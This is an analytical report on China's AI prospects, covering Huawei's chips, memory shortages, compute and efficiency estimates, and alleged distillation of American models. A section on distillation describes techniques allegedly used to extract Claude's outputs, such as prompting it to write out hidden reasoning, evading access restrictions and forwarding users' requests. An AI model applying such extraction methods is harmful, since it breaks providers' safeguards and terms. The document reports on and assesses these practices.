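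Training a leading model takes many SuperPoDs at once. Huawei says communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in clusters of 100,000 chips in ordinary servers. It says its network raises such a cluster's speed from 20 to 35 per cent of its peak (李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If so, the same chips do 1.75 times as much useful work. Huawei has also cited a 2.75-fold improvement, but that figure comes from a simulation. Epoch AI considers networking Huawei's most competitive area, but says there are too few results from real workloads to assume that better networking makes up for weaker chips.

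### Software, and DeepSeek's failed training run

Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer gets. SemiAnalysis ran the same Nvidia system with two programs for serving models, and one produced nearly five times as many tokens per second as the other. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has improved for years because leading AI companies use it heavily and report its problems. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature.

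DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues say that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Training a model is harder than serving it because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can stop the rest. Feng (June 2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips were doing well at serving models but still struggling with training.

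Huawei has since made CANN easier to use. It has published all of CANN's code (Huawei, 2026), and CANN now works with PyTorch and other tools that most AI developers already know. The Ascend 950 also has circuits for the style of programming that CUDA uses. By September, CANN had just over 5,000 monthly active developers, 61 per cent of them outside Huawei. On 1 December, DeepSeek released the program it uses to serve its own models on Ascend chips, as Chu reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026). Other companies no longer have to solve the same problems from scratch.

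Developers have also begun to train large models on Chinese chips. The most impressive is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained without Nvidia hardware. It beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks, according to Udinmwen (2026). If the 50,000 Chinese chips that Meituan says it used were Huawei 910Cs, they were equivalent to about 40,000 Nvidia H100s, enough for a large training run.

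LongCat-2.0 is about as large as leading models, but a few coding results are not enough to establish it as a frontier model. Other examples are smaller or involve only part of the training process. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, after redesigning it to suit the chips, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a team led by Huawei used 1,000 of the same chips on DeepSeek's largest model, but only for post-training, which refines a model after its initial training and usually takes much less computing power. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, lists five models trained on Chinese chips and says developers are still experimenting with moving the earlier stages of training onto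 those chips.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). V5 will be a much better test of the chips than LongCat-2.0, because it can be compared directly with the models DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. If V5 arrives on time and is competitive with other leading Chinese models, Huawei will have solved most of the problems that stopped R2.

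### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei had supplied roughly three quarters of the computing power from Chinese chip designers by the end of 2025. If its share is the same in 2026, Chinese designers, including Huawei, will supply about 1.2 million H100e, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Cambricon is the most important of the others, and its chips are popular with ByteDance. Baidu, Alibaba and Biren are also expanding production. These companies make China less dependent on Huawei, but they compete with it for scarce wafers and memory. China Economic Review reports that Cambricon has raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent because of the memory shortage, and that MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have made similar increases. Epoch AI expects the competition to reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

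### Could the estimate be too low?

Counting arithmetic speed understates Huawei's output for work that depends on memory speed. Serving models is the obvious example, but Patel and colleagues point out that it also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its results. Most of the computing power goes into generating answers. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's chips for 2026 are equivalent to:

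(750,000 × 1.6 + 430,000 × 3.2 + 320,000 × 4) ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.15 million H100s

Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's share would be between 5 and 6 per cent instead of 3.8. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI puts the share at 1.4 per cent in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028, about three times as high as when it counts arithmetic. Nvidia's output is many times larger on either measure.

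Huawei's own factories are a better reason to expect higher output. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They believe it owns and runs several of the new plants that will make its AI chips. They calculate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equal to about 4 million H100e, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. The factories make little difference while memory is short, but they would allow Huawei to expand production quickly if the shortage ended.

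The HBM shortage could end sooner than Epoch AI expects. CXMT builds factories in about 12 months, half the usual time, and plans to triple its output to 600,000 wafers a month, according to Notebookcheck. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) claims that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice SemiAnalysis's figure. Borecraft is a blog and a weak source, and the claim fits poorly with Downing's report that no Chinese company has HBM in volume. Even if the claim were true and Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM doubled in 2026 as a result, Huawei's output would rise only from 3.8 to 4.3 per cent of Nvidia's. The effect would be much larger in later years, when Huawei will have to rely on Chinese HBM for most of its production.

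Huawei is also designing its own HBM, which it will present at a conference in February 2027 (すまほん!!, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*, 2026). Wang and colleagues expect custom memory from Huawei and CXMT to make up for China's disadvantage in bandwidth. That would make each chip more useful, but CXMT would still have to manufacture the stacks.

A change in American policy would have the quickest effect. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not to allow access to lithography machines or TSMC, which suggests that Chinese officials also saw memory as the main obstacle. If Samsung and SK Hynix could sell HBM to China again, Huawei's factories could start using their spare capacity, although both companies are already struggling to meet demand elsewhere.

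Huawei and its customers have given no sign that the shortage is ending. At its September conference, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In December, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on its new M4 model (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

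## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

A developer that can't get more chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have published designs that reduce the computing power needed to train or run a model. Whether such savings could put a Chinese developer ahead depends on how large they are and whether American developers achieve them too.

### How far a compute shortage sets a developer back

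Effective compute combines chips and algorithms in one number:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute, as if it had bought twice as many chips.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year. A follower uses equally good algorithms but has r times less physical compute, so its effective compute is always r times smaller. It reaches the leader's present level after t years, when its own growth has made up the difference:

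G^t = r, so t = ln r ÷ ln G

As an illustration, let physical compute grow 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth of the world's stock of AI chips, and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. G is then 2.5 × 6 = 15:

r = 10: ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

r = 25: ln 25 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.19 years, or about 14 months

A tenfold shortage is realistic. If the 20 developers in ChinaTalk's estimate had shared China's 2.8 million H100 equivalents equally at the end of 2025, each would have had about a twelfth of what OpenAI used.

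The lag is longer if G is lower. The first row below uses the 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites for notable models.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | G | Lag at r = 10 | Lag at r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 6× | 25 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 2.5× | 6× | 15 | 10 months | 14 months |
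| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 14 months | 19 months |
| None | 3× | 3 | 25 months | 35 months |

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that r stays constant. If American compute grew 2.6-fold a year and Chinese compute doubled, r would rise by 30 per cent a year and the lag would grow by a little over a month each year. The formula also does not account for how each side divides its chips between training, experiments and users.

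The formula also works in reverse. Chinese models were seven to nine months behind on the ECI in early December. With G at 15, that lag corresponds to between five and eight times less effective compute:

15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9 and 15^(9/12) ≈ 7.6

If the leading Chinese developers have a tenth of their rivals' chips or less, they have already made up for part of the shortage through better algorithms, distillation or a narrower focus. Making up for the rest is much harder. A developer with a tenth of the compute would need algorithms ten times as efficient as its rivals' to match them through algorithms alone. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, its algorithms would have to be 15 months ahead.

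### Sparse models

Most large Chinese models save arithmetic with the mixture-of-experts design, because each token goes to only a few experts. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each active parameter, meaning each parameter the token actually uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The table applies this rule to four models, using figures from DeepSeek, *Kimi K2* (2025), Hugging Face's *GLM-5* and Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3. For K3, it assumes 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

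| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (late 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (mid-2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (early 2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (mid-2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2 × 10^25 |

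K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so less than 4 per cent of its parameters are active at a time. Training a model of the same size with every parameter active would take 27 times as much arithmetic. The real saving is much smaller, because the fully active model would also be more capable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs make training about twice as efficient.

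Even Moonshot's most successful model, K3, is a poor example of algorithms replacing chips. Moonshot says that K3's design, data and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If the assumed token count is right, K3 also used nearly seven times as much compute, so effective compute grew about 17-fold in a year. Roughly two thirds of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from using more compute.

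Zhipu had extended the GLM-5 series to GLM-5.4 by late November. GLM-5.1 has exactly the same architecture as GLM-5, according to SemiAnalysis, so Zhipu must have improved it through further training.

### Cheaper attention

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with all the previous ones and keeps a record of every token in memory. After a million tokens of input, each new token requires a million comparisons in every attention layer.

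DeepSeek V4 alternates between two shortcuts, both described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and a quick 4-bit search then picks the most relevant entries, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains. Other layers merge 128 tokens at a time and use all the resulting entries. According to LMSYS (2026), which develops software for serving models, every layer also looks at the last 128 tokens uncompressed. For a million tokens:

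1,000,000 ÷ 4 = 250,000 entries, of which the model uses 512

1,000,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 7,800 entries, all of which the model uses

DeepSeek reports that, at this length, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory for its record of earlier tokens. The memory saving is especially useful in China, where a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make.

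In three quarters of its attention layers, Moonshot's K3 keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as it reads, so the computation needed for each new token in those layers doesn't grow with the input. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, this cut memory use by up to 75 per cent in an earlier experimental model and made output up to six times as fast for a million tokens.

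K3 also changes how information passes between layers. A standard model adds each layer's output to a running total, but K3 learns which earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's tests, this design needed 20 per cent less training compute to match a standard model. The savings from K3's attention design are largest for long documents and for agents that work through many steps, and much smaller for short questions.

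### Lower precision and better code

Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits, but rounding errors can spoil training. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic when 16-bit was standard, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits. At 8 bits, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1.6 TB of memory and needs 12 of Huawei's 144 GB Ascend 950DTs. At 4 bits, it needs six. V4's saving is slightly smaller because its other parameters aren't stored in 4 bits.

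DeepSeek also wrote V3's training code to work around the slow links between its H800 chips. The chips calculated and exchanged data at the same time, and each token went to experts on no more than four servers. For V4, DeepSeek tested a new program for dividing up the experts' work. *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article, reports that the program made serving 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. According to the article, DeepSeek almost certainly used Nvidia chips for V4's initial training, although the company's report does not name the hardware.

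Digital Today reports that Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.2 using only Huawei's Ascend chips. If so, GLM-5.2 is stronger evidence than Meituan's LongCat-2.0 that Huawei's chips can train strong models, because GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model until K3.

Writing low-level chip code requires specialists, who are scarce, but AI models can now do some of the work. Moonshot tested K3 by giving it up to 24 hours to rewrite and improve such code for chips from Nvidia and another company. Such tools could reduce the software advantage that has kept Chinese developers using Nvidia chips.

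### What DeepSeek's training figure left out

Much of the belief that algorithms can replace chips comes from DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 in 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure covers only V3's final training. It excludes staff, earlier research and experiments with designs and data, and the later training of R1.

The number is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of repeating the run with a finished recipe, but it greatly understates the cost of developing it. V3 was also small by current standards, at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the estimate for K3.

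### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold rate used in the formula comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced the method behind the ECI. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, the paper first used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7).

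They then estimated how much the best models would have improved with no increase in compute, and got 0.297 units a year:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The size of the gains is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families imply yearly gains of four- or fivefold, but the third implies 20-fold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Total progress was 0.55 units a year, so algorithms contributed a little more than half of it. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that their share is now 60 to 80 per cent.

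*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, finds that the compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster, by 16- to 60-fold a year. One reader objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat those two.

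Even so, MIRI's measure is relevant to a follower, because at those rates, reproducing a given capability takes a tenth as much compute after seven to ten months, which is close to China's actual lag. But the measure doesn't show how a follower could build something better than the leader has.

### What a run of 10^26 operations needs

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a report by a Chinese technology site. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

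An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If it achieves 40 per cent of that for 90 days, a run of 10^26 operations needs:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,500 H100s

The run would need just over 1 per cent of China's chip stock at the end of 2025, including rented chips. In theory, either Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips or the capacity Tencent rented in Japan would be enough. With 750 H100s, the limit under the November rule, the run would take more than ten years.

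So a shortage of chips for the final training run can't explain most of China's lag. Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and a run of this size would occupy less than 3 per cent of that capacity for three months. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because a developer also needs it for experiments and for generating training data.

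The word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure also allows exceptions. The 10^26 figure includes later training as well as pretraining, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He considers 3 × 10^26 possible for Fable 5 and expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for the next, larger model. These are guesses, but a run of 1.5 × 10^27 would take about 490,000 H100s for 90 days, a sixth of China's stock. Few if any Chinese developers could assemble that many.

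### Who gains more from a better algorithm?

A method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the ratio of two developers' effective compute unchanged. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such improvements. The access effect is that a given capability becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a large budget uses the same improvement to build something better. A developer with less compute therefore reaches existing capabilities sooner than it otherwise would, but the developer with more compute usually reaches new ones first.

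Pilz and colleagues note an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so further investment brings the leader almost nothing. Similarly, Chinese and American models both score close to 100 per cent in competition mathematics. A follower can catch up with the leader on such tasks but can't overtake it.

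The side with more chips may also gain more from the same method. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of these improvements less than doubled efficiency on their own, and their gains were about the same at every scale tested. But the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

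One study estimates that the algorithmic improvements it examined had raised efficiency 3,360-fold since 2012 at a scale of about 10^22 operations. This estimate extrapolates to the study's compute figure for a notable 2023 model, though the largest runs used far more. At 10^16 operations, about a millionth of that scale, the gain might be only 20-fold. On average, each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the gain by about 2.3.

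That average probably exaggerates China's disadvantage today. It is based on experiments with models of up to 29 million parameters, and most of the effect comes from the transformer, which both countries adopted years ago. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found little sign that gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence matters less when companies compare new methods with recent ones at the scale they currently use. If K3 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, Moonshot trains at a large enough scale to get most of the benefit.

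*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no gain until a developer has enough training compute to use them. A developer below that threshold could not use better algorithms to make up for missing chips at all. K3's progress over K2 is evidence that Chinese developers are not in that position.

### Finding new methods takes chips too

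A shortage of chips also slows the search for better algorithms. Researchers test many ideas that fail, and a method that pays off only at large scale can look useless in a small test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this search:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same amount of labour as its rival but a tenth of the research compute, a developer would progress at about 35 per cent of the rival's speed. It would need 6.6 times as much labour, human or AI, to keep up. These figures depend on assumed exponents for labour and compute, but any model in which experiments matter gives a similar disadvantage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats investment in compute as the driver of algorithmic progress. On that view, a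 follower that relied on its own discoveries would fall further behind.

Chinese developers can build on each other's discoveries because they share them. GLM-5 uses the sparse attention that DeepSeek developed, and one piece of code that K3 had to optimise was for another DeepSeek design. If five developers like the one above pooled all their work without duplicating any, they would progress about 1.8 times as fast as the single American rival.

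American companies share much less, so they presumably repeat many of one another's experiments. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to its internal work. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

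Secrecy gives American companies an advantage because they can read what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish and add their own unpublished methods. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for a model it has not released. If most of its training runs stayed below 10^26 operations, much of the improvement must have come from better methods and data. Sharing research can help Chinese companies narrow the gap, but it is unlikely to put them ahead while American companies can use the same papers.

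A shortage of chips may lead Chinese researchers to savings that richer companies overlook. DeepSeek, for example, found a way around the slow links between H800 chips, which a company with ordinary H100s had less need to do. But American companies also want to save compute, because they need the same chips for experiments and for serving users. Anthropic's modest training runs suggest that American developers have learned to be efficient too.

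### How large a breakthrough would it take?

A new training method can make a model outperform one with better pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI (149 compared with 137). Most of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

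A Chinese discovery of that size could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, but the lead might not last long. DeepSeek needed only four months to beat OpenAI's first small reasoning model, with far less compute than OpenAI had. American developers would probably copy a Chinese breakthrough at least as quickly and then apply it with more chips. To stay ahead for more than one round of releases, the Chinese developer would probably have to keep its methods and model weights secret. Other Chinese developers could then no longer build on its work, and they might share less of their own in return.

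## Can China overtake by copying American models?

American developers publish little about how they train their models, but they sell the models' answers to most people who want them. Training another model on those answers, called distillation, is now the most disputed explanation for China's progress. Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would be a more powerful way to copy it.

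### How a model learns from a better one

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer puts many questions to a better model, called the teacher, and trains another model, called the student, to give the same answers. The developer doesn't have to pay experts to write good answers, and the student doesn't have to find them by trial and error. If the student solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts and the teacher in 80%, the student needs 100 attempts on average to produce a correct solution, while the teacher needs 1.25.

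Training on a teacher model's worked reasoning passes on more of its method than training on its final answers alone, and avoids much of the reinforcement learning that produced that method. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with large-scale reinforcement learning, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on R1's reasoning.

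American companies often hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers. The student then learns from its own mistakes, which the teacher's answers would rarely contain. This reduces the need for human graders and is most useful for work like essays or business advice, where no program can check the result. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way, giving it marking criteria and using its scores in reinforcement learning.

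Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the methods on a small model. Training on a teacher's answers alone brought it to 55.0 per cent on the same contest. Adding reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6 per cent. Adding the teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts instead raised it to 74.4 per cent, with about a tenth as much computing power. Alibaba owned the teacher and could read the probability it gave to each word, which customers of American models generally can't do. But Microsoft researchers later showed that a similar method works using only the teacher's text.

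### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, has published figures for four companies:

| Company | Claude exchanges | Period | Published |
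|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | – | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September 2026 |

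The June figure comes from a letter to two senators, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That figure overlaps with the September figure for Alibaba, which WDEZ reported, so the two can't be added.

DeepSeek's alleged average in July was about 860,000 exchanges a day, nearly six times the total that Anthropic had reported for it in February. But some of the later exchanges were of a different kind. According to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding Kimi users' requests to Claude and returning Claude's replies, and said DeepSeek did something similar. Such exchanges show what real customers ask, but each is probably less useful for copying a model than a question designed to draw out a particular skill. Forwarding requests would also have reduced the load on Moonshot's own chips.

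These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and advocates tighter export controls. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses and account data that in some cases matched named staff. SCSP, an American think tank, takes the threat seriously, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

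The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company told the reviewers that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages that could include AI-written text.

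### The US government's case against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable went public (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

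The interval was 37 days counting from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, which is still too short for Fable to have shaped most of K3's training. If K3 took 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would have needed about 58 days for the initial training alone. But 37 days is enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage, when developers refine a model's coding and reasoning. Xian's reply therefore rebuts the charge that Fable shaped most of K3's training, but not the more important charge that K3's developers used its answers in the last stage.

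In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) of similar campaigns. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the accusation but doesn't show how much distillation improved K3.

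The advisory contains careless errors. It lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of the list, but GPT-5 wasn't released until August, after the stated period had ended. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These errors don't clear either company, but they make it hard to accept the agencies' broader judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

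### What is ordinary practice, and what is illegal

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one case it describes, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

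This evidence is stronger than the accusations in one way, because the researchers described the work themselves. But it concerns smaller projects, which often used American models that were no longer the best available. It shows that the practice is common in China, but not how much it has contributed to the leading Chinese models.

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors, but breaking a contract is different from stealing. According to Shen, several AI experts pointed out in July that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation either. American companies have a better legal argument against the use of fraudulent accounts than against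 the copying.

Chinese regulators made the same distinction at meetings in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

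### How much of China's progress does it explain?

In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, estimated the American lead at six to nine months. He said it could have been twice as long, 12 to 18 months, if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

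Chhabra did not explain how he got his figure, but the formula for effective compute offers a rough check. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a follower has only its own chips and equally good algorithms, a given lag implies this shortage of chips:

12 months: 15^(12/12) = 15 times fewer

18 months: 15^(18/12) ≈ 58 times fewer

OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the follower would have had between 29,000 and 113,000. That is plausible for a company of Moonshot's size. Alibaba and ByteDance probably have more, so distillation was probably worth less to them than Chhabra suggests.

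A small amount of data can make a large difference because it comes late in training. Suppose Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each:

23 million × 2,000 = 46 billion tokens

6 × 104 billion active parameters × 46 billion ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations

Training on all of this data once would take about 0.15 per cent of the compute estimated for K3's initial training. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, the data would cost a little over $1 million. Whatever it gained from distillation, Moonshot still had to design K3, train it on trillions of other tokens and find the chips to do so.

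### What happened when American companies tightened their safeguards

American companies now check customers' identities more strictly, look for accounts that send large numbers of similar requests, and share what they find with one another. Anthropic is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The September advisory recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, but a company that is too quick to suspect customers will give honest ones worse answers.

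Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" linked to distillation. Many may have belonged to resellers, whose customers include Chinese users who want to use Claude rather than copy it.

Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on renting chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

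One anonymous source is weak evidence for the effect of the safeguards, and GLM-5.5 would have been hard to build even without them. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November instead. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the company can still make progress with less help from American models. Moonshot also released a much better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, though the company may have collected the data earlier.

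### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student model that only imitates its teacher will tend to copy the teacher's mistakes, but developers can do better by discarding wrong answers before training or taking the best answers from several teachers. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with just 14 billion parameters that learned largely from material written by GPT-4o. It beat GPT-4o only in the skills that its developers had concentrated on, scoring 56.1 per cent to GPT-4o's 50.6 on the science test GPQA and also doing better on a set of contest mathematics problems. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 3.0 per cent to GPT-4o's 39.4.

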